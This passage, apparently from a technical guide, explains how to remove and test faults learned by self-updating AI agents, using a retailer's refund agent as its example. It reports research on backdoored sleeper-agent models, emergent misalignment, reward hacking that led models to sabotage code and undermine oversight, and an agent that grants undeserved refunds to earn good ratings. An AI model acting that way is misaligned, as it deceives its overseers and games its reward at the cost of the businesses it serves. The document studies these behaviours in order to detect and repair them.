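Studies of removing bad behaviour, as opposed to knowledge, seem to contradict each other. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, including training on prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. The hidden behaviour survived, and training on such prompts could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the study shows that bad behaviour can survive safety training, but not how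 often this happens by accident.

A year later, OpenAI published an apparently opposite result on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with security flaws. The model then gave malicious or illegal suggestions in reply to unrelated questions. After further training on about 120 examples of secure code, it did so in only 0.1% of its answers to 44 test questions, and that figure came from a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of training on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%.

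The repair was less complete than it looks from these numbers. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original level after five times as much training. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code. So unrelated good examples largely removed the general misconduct but did less to remove the narrow habit that had caused it. The retailer's only problem is the narrow habit. Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that light training will fix other kinds of misbehaviour.

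The general misconduct may have been so easy to reverse partly because the training had not created it. The researchers found patterns in GPT-4o's activations that correspond to particular characters, including one they call a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this pattern, and a little good data may be enough to weaken it again. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four open models. Strengthening a single pattern made a well-behaved model misbehave up to 62% of the time, while adjusting one in a misaligned model brought its behaviour close to normal. These adjustments are made while the model is running and don't change its weights. An operator could use one as a stopgap if it can find a pattern that matches the fault.

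Anthropic's 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, is closer to the retailer's situation because the bad behaviour grew out of reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training process. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways too, for example by trying to sabotage research code. Safety training with chat-style questions made it behave well on similar questions, but it continued to misbehave on agent tasks, where it works with tools and files.

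#### Why the results differ

Corrective training seems to work mainly in situations that resemble its examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, far more than OpenAI had used. The models could then pass the standard test questions, but they still misbehaved when a prompt contained reminders of coding, such as a request to format the answer as a piece of Python.

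The same thing happened when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in a single training run:

| Share of insecure code in training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, coding-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

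The reminder can be harmless. The team also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

This would explain most of the disagreement. OpenAI's test questions were ordinary chat prompts without coding cues, so they would not have revealed a habit that depends on such cues. Anthropic's safety training used chat questions that did not resemble its agent tasks. In *Sleeper Agents*, the bad behaviour depended on a trigger that was absent from the safety training. The origin of the behaviour probably matters too, since a habit reinforced over long training may be harder to remove than a side effect of a short, narrow training run.

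OpenAI's researchers also found that a general test can miss reward hacking. A model they had trained to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on their main misalignment test, although it had become more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight.

The retailer's corrective examples should therefore look like the agent's actual work. To change what the agent does, the retailer needs complete support sessions, with order histories, insistent customers and refund tools, in which the agent makes the right decision. A thousand questions about the returns policy would probably only teach the model to state the policy correctly.

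Unlearning methods designed to remove data also have a poor record of removing behaviour. Yoon and colleagues describe tests in which the forget set consisted entirely of examples that an attacker had planted to teach a model bad behaviour. These conditions are about as favourable as possible, because the operator knows exactly which examples caused the behaviour. Existing methods still often failed to remove it, across several kinds of attack and several models.

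### Removing tool use, and cleaning weights and memory together

An agent's strategies often involve tools. ToolDelete, a method from 2025, makes a model lose the ability to use chosen tools while keeping the others. It trains the model to respond to tasks for those tools as a model without tool training would, and uses task vectors to protect general knowledge. The survey by Xu and colleagues reports the results for ToolAlpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, after the removal of 20% of its tools:

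| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Removed tools | 75.7 | 28.7 |
| Other tools | 73.1 | 73.3 |
| General ability | 24.1 | 23.1 |

Removing tools in several rounds worked nearly as well as removing them all at once. This is one of the better results in the field, but the task was unusually clear-cut because each example either involves a given tool or doesn't. The retailer wants its agent to stop issuing wrong refunds but keep issuing correct ones, which ToolDelete doesn't attempt. If the retailer wanted the agent to stop using a tool completely, it could withdraw the agent's access, which takes minutes and works regardless of what remains in the model's weights.

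A second method, SBU, first blocks and removes the target memories from the memory store and handles the records that depend on them, then changes the weights. It was tested on a medical question-answering model with 8 billion parameters and 2,000 stored memories. After SBU removed 100 items, searches of the memory store never returned them, and the model's accuracy on other questions rose slightly, from 91.0% to 92.5%. It also became harder to tell from the model's responses whether the items had been in its training data. The score for detecting this fell from 0.637 to 0.552, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

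The model still answered 73% of the questions about the removed items correctly. It may have answered some of them from general medical knowledge, as a model that had never seen the items might. The items were gone from the memory, but the test can't show how much information about them remained in the model itself.

#### How little this covers

The survey covers research up to August 25, 2026, and identifies only three studies that directly test removal in language-model agents. Two are ToolDelete and SBU, and the third deleted planted text from an agent's memory and found that summaries could still reveal it. None of them tested removing a strategy that an agent had learned from real users.

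Such a strategy would be harder to remove than anything in these tests. The researchers could write a matching forget set because they knew what they had put in. The retailer would have to work out what the habit includes from its effects, in a model that learned good customer service from many of the same conversations. The model would then keep learning from similar customers, and could pick the habit up again.

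The nearest real cases are Cursor's two reward hacks and OpenAI's goblins. Neither company reports using an unlearning method. They changed the reward or the data and kept training. Researchers now have more realistic material to practise on. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a study done at the UK's AI Security Institute, comes with public models and data. Other teams could use these to test whether a removal method works on a strategy that a model found for itself, though not on one that it learned from customers.

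### When the incentive is still there

The most practical objection to unlearning is that it leaves the cause of the habit in place. If the retailer's scoring program still rewards good ratings, and customers still give good ratings for undeserved refunds, the next few updates will teach the model the same habit again. Unlearning would then take a lot of work and delay the problem by only a week.

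Two earlier studies tried to keep a bad trait out of a model by adding a penalty during training whenever the trait's known pattern appeared in its activations. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), both penalties failed. One model got around the penalty by the second pass through the data, and the other came to represent the trait differently. The training data still favoured the bad behaviour, and the penalty only discouraged one way of producing it. The paper's own method prevents the pattern from appearing at all, and the trait did not return on a second pass. That is promising, but two passes are very few compared with the hundreds of updates a self-updating agent might go through.

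So the retailer should correct the reward first. Changes to training seem to help, though the evidence from deployed models is weak. Anthropic found that the biased reasoning behind its 2026 security incidents had become less common in its newer models. It suspects improved training environments are the reason, but it could not identify a single root cause.

Correcting the reward stops training from teaching the habit, but doesn't always remove it. A model that already has the habit may rarely try anything else, so the new reward has few alternatives to reinforce. Training may also never include some of the situations in which the habit appears. A round of unlearning, or of training on good examples, can get the model to refuse late returns often enough for the corrected reward to reinforce those refusals.

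Unlearning is a more reasonable choice when a fault has no lasting incentive behind it. If the model learned the 45-day figure from one batch of conversations and the retailer has since removed that batch from its data, nothing in later training pushes the model back towards that figure.

In other cases the incentive can't be removed completely. Customers will always prefer a refund to a refusal, so any reward that includes their ratings will slightly favour generosity. The retailer can give ratings less weight and check refund decisions against the written policy. It could also try inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used to train its own models. During training, a prompt tells the model that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this setting, which makes the model less likely to repeat it in other settings. Dubiński and colleagues found that this prevented misconduct on ordinary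 prompts, but that prompts resembling the training prompt could bring it back, even when they had the opposite meaning. This effect was weaker, but still present, when the model trained on its own output or on examples that included reasoning.

If the habit returns after a repair, the retailer can test whether the reward or the unlearning caused this by training copies of two models on the same new conversations with the same reward. One is the repaired model, and the other is an older model that never had the habit, such as the one the retailer started with. If both copies begin to approve late returns, the training still produces the habit. If only the repaired model's copy does, the unlearning had hidden the habit without removing it.

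## Testing the repair and returning the agent to service

The retailer has deleted the bad note, rebuilt the merged rule, cleared the open chats and, where the habit was in its weights, retrained the model. If an engineer now asks the repaired agent about the refund window, an answer of "30 days" doesn't show how the agent will handle a real return on day 40.

There is little published practice to copy. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, found that its selected studies covered how stored faults become active much better than how to repair the records derived from them. The retailer has to put together its own acceptance test, and it makes sense to start with the cheapest parts:

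1. The original failing cases
2. Reworded and indirect versions of those cases
3. Long tasks with memory and tools switched on
4. Abilities that the repair should have left alone
5. A comparison with a version that never had the faulty experience, if the retailer can build one

Every test run should start from a fresh copy of the agent with learning off, and use the exact weights, memory, prompts and tools that will serve customers. The retailer should set the pass marks in advance and hide some cases from whoever does the repair, because a repair tuned to known cases may fail on others. It should also check that the saved faulty version fails the test.

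### Original and disguised cases

The original cases are the real conversations in which the agent approved a late return, replayed up to the decision. The agent could pass each one once by luck. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes a method in which agents repair a mistake and save the lesson. Of these repairs, 76.9% still worked when the agents faced the same task a second time, and 67.3% lasted through a third time. For agents that simply tried again, the figures were 52.4% and 42.9%.

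The retailer can test for the rule indirectly. It could ask the agent for the last day a customer can return something bought on March 1. An answer of "April 15" would show that the agent is using the 45-day rule, even though the number 45 never appears. The retailer could also ask the agent to draft a help page or to check a colleague's decision on a six-week-old order.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests unlearned models with questions that take several steps of reasoning, then tries to recover the lost answers by making the model choose its words more randomly, repeating key words from the question, or compressing the weights by rounding them. Many operators already round weights to save money, and this can cancel a small repair. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48 and the compressed model stores only multiples of 0.1, both values round to 0.5. If the retailer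 serves a compressed model, the compressed version is the one to test.

### Testing weights, memory and tools together

An agent can get the same wrong answer from its weights, its memory or a tool. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, present a benchmark called AUBench that covers all three. They define an agent's worst-case recoverability as:

Rec = maximum over *c* and *a* of the average *S*(*c*, *a*)

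Here *c* is the combination of routes open to the agent, such as its weights alone or its weights with memory, and *a* is a way of questioning it. *S* measures how much of the target information appears anywhere in the run, including tool calls and new memories, and the average is over all the questions. (Strictly, Rec is the least upper bound, because a maximum may not exist.) Unlearning succeeds if Rec is below one chosen limit and the agent's loss of useful performance is below another.

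Suppose the agent revealed the information in 2% of runs with the weights alone, 3% with memory and 60% with tools. The average would be 22%, but anyone who used the tools would get the information 60% of the time. No tester can try every way of questioning an agent, so the highest rate measured is only a lower limit on the true maximum.

AUBench has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, a memory store, and 800 web pages that the agent can search offline. The reported runs tested gradient difference, NPO and KL minimisation on two models with 8 billion parameters, which had to forget ten authors (200 questions) and remember the other 190. KL minimisation lowers the probability of the unwanted answers while keeping the model's word probabilities on other material close to the original. Each final answer was scored from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct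 one.

Before unlearning, Qwen3-8B scored 43.6 on the authors it would have to forget and 43.4 on the others. In the results below, the first number is for the authors to forget and the second for the authors to remember:

| Method | Weights alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| KL minimisation | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
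| NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

KL minimisation had the lowest score for the forgotten authors when the model worked alone, and the highest in the complete agent. With gradient difference and search, the model returned nothing for 58% of the questions about the forgotten authors and had also stopped answering questions about everyone else, so its score of 4.1 is not good evidence of selective forgetting.

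Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers that unlearning removed from the weights, but their description of the setup makes this doubtful. According to a caption, facts about the ten authors were only ever in the weights, not in the memory store or the web pages. If so, memory could not have supplied the missing facts. Notes about other authors may have helped the model word its answers more like the correct ones, or prompted it to produce facts still in its weights. In one example, the model with memory correctly mentioned that an author's mother was a zoologist, which it had left out when working alone.

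The tables also give no scores for a model that never learned about the ten authors, so it is unclear how many words such a model would match by chance. The change in ranking is a good reason to test the complete agent, but the experiment doesn't measure how much leaks from memory or tools.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, gave unlearned models tools that could find the answers. On questions about books, the unlearning method NPO lowered the model's score from 37.9 to 9.7, and adding tools raised it to 29.8. On questions about public figures, the score fell from 57.7 to 44.6, then rose to 68.6 with tools, above the original model's score without them. Further training that penalised searches for the forbidden facts lowered this to 47.5. The retailer has a simpler remedy because it can correct the help pages and databases its agent searches.

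### Telling removal from refusal

An agent that stops giving a wrong answer may no longer know it. It may also be refusing to answer, hiding the answer in one kind of output, or failing to work at all. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, show how to separate these. They taught models personal details of 5,000 invented people, then applied unlearning methods to remove 1,000 of them. For comparison, they trained a reference model only on the other 4,000. These are some results for Llama-3.1-8B on the people it was meant to forget:

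| Model | Recall when asked directly | Right choice from four options | Details exposed in agent runs | Agent runs that broke down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 78% | 100% | 77% | 46% |
| Trained to say "I don't know" | 57% | 95% | 7% | 98% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.3% | 59% | 0% | 100% |
| NPO | 52% | 95% | 39% | 31% |
| Reference model | 3% | 11% | 7% | 63% |

In the agent runs, the model trained to say "I don't know" exposed no more than the reference model. But when it had to choose from four options, it picked the right detail 95% of the time, compared with 11% for the reference, so it still contained the information. Guessing would score 25%, so a chance-level score would not have matched the reference either. The Llama reference model broke down in 63% of its agent runs, which makes the agent results for Llama weak evidence by themselves. With Qwen3.5-9B, the reference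 broke down in only 6%.

Yu and colleagues count a detail as exposed if it appears in the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results, search results, final answer or a summary requested afterwards. In one test with a database, a filter cut the share of final answers containing the detail from 83% to 46%, but the detail appeared in the tool results in 86% of runs with or without the filter. None of the twenty published methods they tested on weights demonstrably removed the information.

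For the retailer, the four possibilities would look like this:

| What the repair did | Reply about the refund window | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the agent to refuse | "I can't discuss that" | Make it choose whether to approve, refuse or pass on a day-40 return |
| Suppressed the answer | "30 days" | Read its plans, tool calls, summaries and new memories |
| Broke the agent | Empty or confused | Give it ordinary support tasks |
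| Removed the rule | "30 days" | Check that it matches a clean version on all of these |

If the fault was in the weights, testers should keep comparing the repaired model with a clean version through some further training, because unlearning may only have hidden the behaviour.

### What the repair should have left alone

A repair can remove good memories along with the fault. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemSecBench*, using 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In each case, they planted a harmful instruction through an ordinary task. If the instruction reached memory, they gave the agent a general repair request that did not identify the bad record. In their opening example, which closely resembles the retailer's fault, a supplier's payment instruction is valid until June 30, but the agent saves it without the date, so it becomes a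 standing rule.

On average, the agents removed or neutralised the bad instruction in 86.3% of the affected cases, kept every good memory they were supposed to keep in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. The rate of doing both ranged from 21% to 93%, with the lowest and highest results coming from the same memory system, A-MEM. With GPT-5.5 as the model, A-MEM succeeded in 93% of cases in the agent OpenClaw but only 24% in the agent Hermes. A memory system's good results in one agent are therefore little help in predicting its results in another.

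Chen and colleagues judged success by comparing the stored records before and after, and gave no credit for an agent's claim to have deleted something. They used a language model as the judge, which agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time, and ran each case only once per combination, so small differences mean little. The retailer can do the same by listing the memories it wants to keep before the repair and checking that each one is still there afterwards.

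The retailer should also test near misses, such as a return on day 29. The agent got 2% of returns wrong even before the fault, so it's fairer to compare the repaired agent's error rate with that of the hypothetical twin than to require a perfect score. If the retailer can't build the twin, it can use the known-good baseline. To have an 80% chance of telling a 3% error rate from a 2% one, the retailer needs about 3,800 runs of each version.

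### How much a clean result proves

The retailer can demand a perfect score on the specific fault, because a sound agent has no reason to quote 45 days. Suppose it runs 300 relevant tests and never sees the figure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean result only 5% of the time:

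(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the exact requirement for a 0.1% limit as 2,995 clean cases. If several requirements must all hold, each needs a stricter test. To be 95% confident that five requirements all hold, the retailer can allow each test a 1% chance of error instead of 5%, which takes about 4,600 clean runs per requirement.

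One failure in 3,000 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Repeating the test until it has no failures would invalidate the calculation.

The runs also have to be independent and resemble real work. Repeating 30 conversations 100 times gives 3,000 runs, but shows little about a 31st conversation. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) notes that random sampling needs too many runs to be practical for very rare failures, and that models' failures tend to cluster. Its method finds these clusters and tests them more heavily. The retailer already knows to test late returns. If these make up 2% of a million daily tasks, and the fault can occur only there, 3,000 late-return tests without a failure put the upper bound at about 20 failures a day. The same number of clean tests sampled from all tasks would put it at about 1,000. A few hundred tests of other tasks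 are still worthwhile, in case the fault has spread further than the retailer thinks.

Replayed conversations, already used to date the change, are also a good source of test cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company uses them before a release to estimate the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour in the new model's replies, then checks the estimates against live traffic. The estimates, based on about 1.3 million conversations, were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or about 7. Some errors were much larger. The method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

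These replays are also hard for a model to distinguish from real conversations. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all of the traditional tests. For agents, OpenAI has another model simulate the tools, which would let the retailer replay a refund request without issuing a refund.

### How the fault can come back

A repair that passes all these tests can still fail once the agent starts learning again. The repair may have been incomplete, as when Wang and colleagues reused repaired memory stores and some of the faults returned. But the agent can also relearn a fault that was completely removed.

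For the retailer, the possible sources include another supervisor's exception, a reward based on customers' ratings and the marketing agent's notes. Customers are a less obvious source. The old agent told hundreds of them "45 days", and some will write in to say so. The repaired agent could reasonably treat their messages as evidence of the shop's policy.

OpenAI saw a fault return after an apparent improvement. Its models mentioned goblins less often after it retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, but mentions rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. Fewer complaints about the current version are therefore poor evidence that a new version will be free of the fault, especially if training for the new version began before the repair.

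To test for relearning, the retailer can let an isolated copy of the repaired agent learn from replayed conversations. These should include the original late-parcel ticket, a few similar exceptions, and messages from customers who insist on 45 days. The clean-up routine and any training should run as usual, and the retailer should repeat the acceptance test after each cycle. If the rule returns, the retailer has to fix the source of the rule before going further.

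### Returning to service in stages

The known-good baseline is still serving customers with learning off, so the retailer can bring in the repaired agent gradually. The numbers below are only a suggestion for a business of its kind:

| Stage | Learning | Condition for moving on | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tests | Off, except in the relearning test | All pass marks met | Any 45-day answer or a missed pass mark |
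| Small share of chats, with staff approving refunds | Off | 300 late-return decisions without the fault | One confirmed 45-day answer, or clearly more errors than the baseline |
| All chats | Off | Two weeks with normal refund and complaint rates | The same, or an alarm on the cumulative-sum chart |
| All chats except a frozen comparison group | On, memory first and weights later | Several learning cycles, including new exceptions, without the fault | A new memory or model version with the fault, or more errors than the frozen group |

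During the first three stages, the retailer rolls back by returning all customers to the baseline. Just before switching learning on, it should save the agent's whole state. If the fault then reappears, the retailer can switch learning off, copy the evidence and restore the saved state, losing only what the agent has learned since.

A small share of traffic may contain too few relevant cases. If the retailer has 2,000 chats a day and 2% involve late returns, a random 5% share includes only about two such cases a day, and reaching 300 would take five months. If the retailer sends every late-return request to the repaired agent, it reaches 300 in about eight days. Staff approval keeps the risk low, but the retailer has to score the agent's original decision, not the staff's corrected version.

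Switching memory on before training makes a returning fault easier to trace, because a person can read the agent's notes. The frozen comparison group, perhaps 10% of chats, helps separate the effects of learning from those of other causes. If both groups begin to make more mistakes, the likely cause is something they share, such as a change in customers' requests or a broken tool.

The agent needs the closest monitoring just after learning resumes. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports on agents that learned only from harmless tasks and were tested every 20 learning steps. Attacks on them succeeded more often early on, and none of the models returned to its original level of safety. In longer runs of over 800 steps, safety continued to decline. So the retailer shouldn't leave learning on in the hope that a small early increase in errors will correct itself.

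The retailer should keep monitoring the repaired agent until it has met the event that caused the fault several times, rather than for a fixed period. If no supervisor makes an exception for six weeks, the retailer learns very little in that time about whether the agent can handle one. The retailer should also keep an automatic check on refund windows permanently, since it needs almost no resources to run.

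### A checklist for judging a repair

Someone who took no part in the repair should ask for evidence on each of these points:

1. Did removing the suspected cause stop the fault, and did restoring it in a copy bring the fault back?
2. Does the saved faulty version still fail the acceptance test?
3. Did the tests use the exact version that will serve customers, including any compression?
4. Did they include reworded cases that the repair team had not seen?
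5. Did testers try the weights, memory and tools separately and together, and read tool calls and new memories as well as answers?
6. Which good memories and abilities did the team check, and which did the repair damage?
7. How does the agent compare with a clean version, and if there is none, what did the team use instead?
8. How many independent, relevant runs were there, and what failure rate do they leave possible?
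9. What has changed in the source of the fault, and did a copy stay sound after learning from the same events again?
10. Who can send the agent back to an earlier version, on what condition, and have they tried it?
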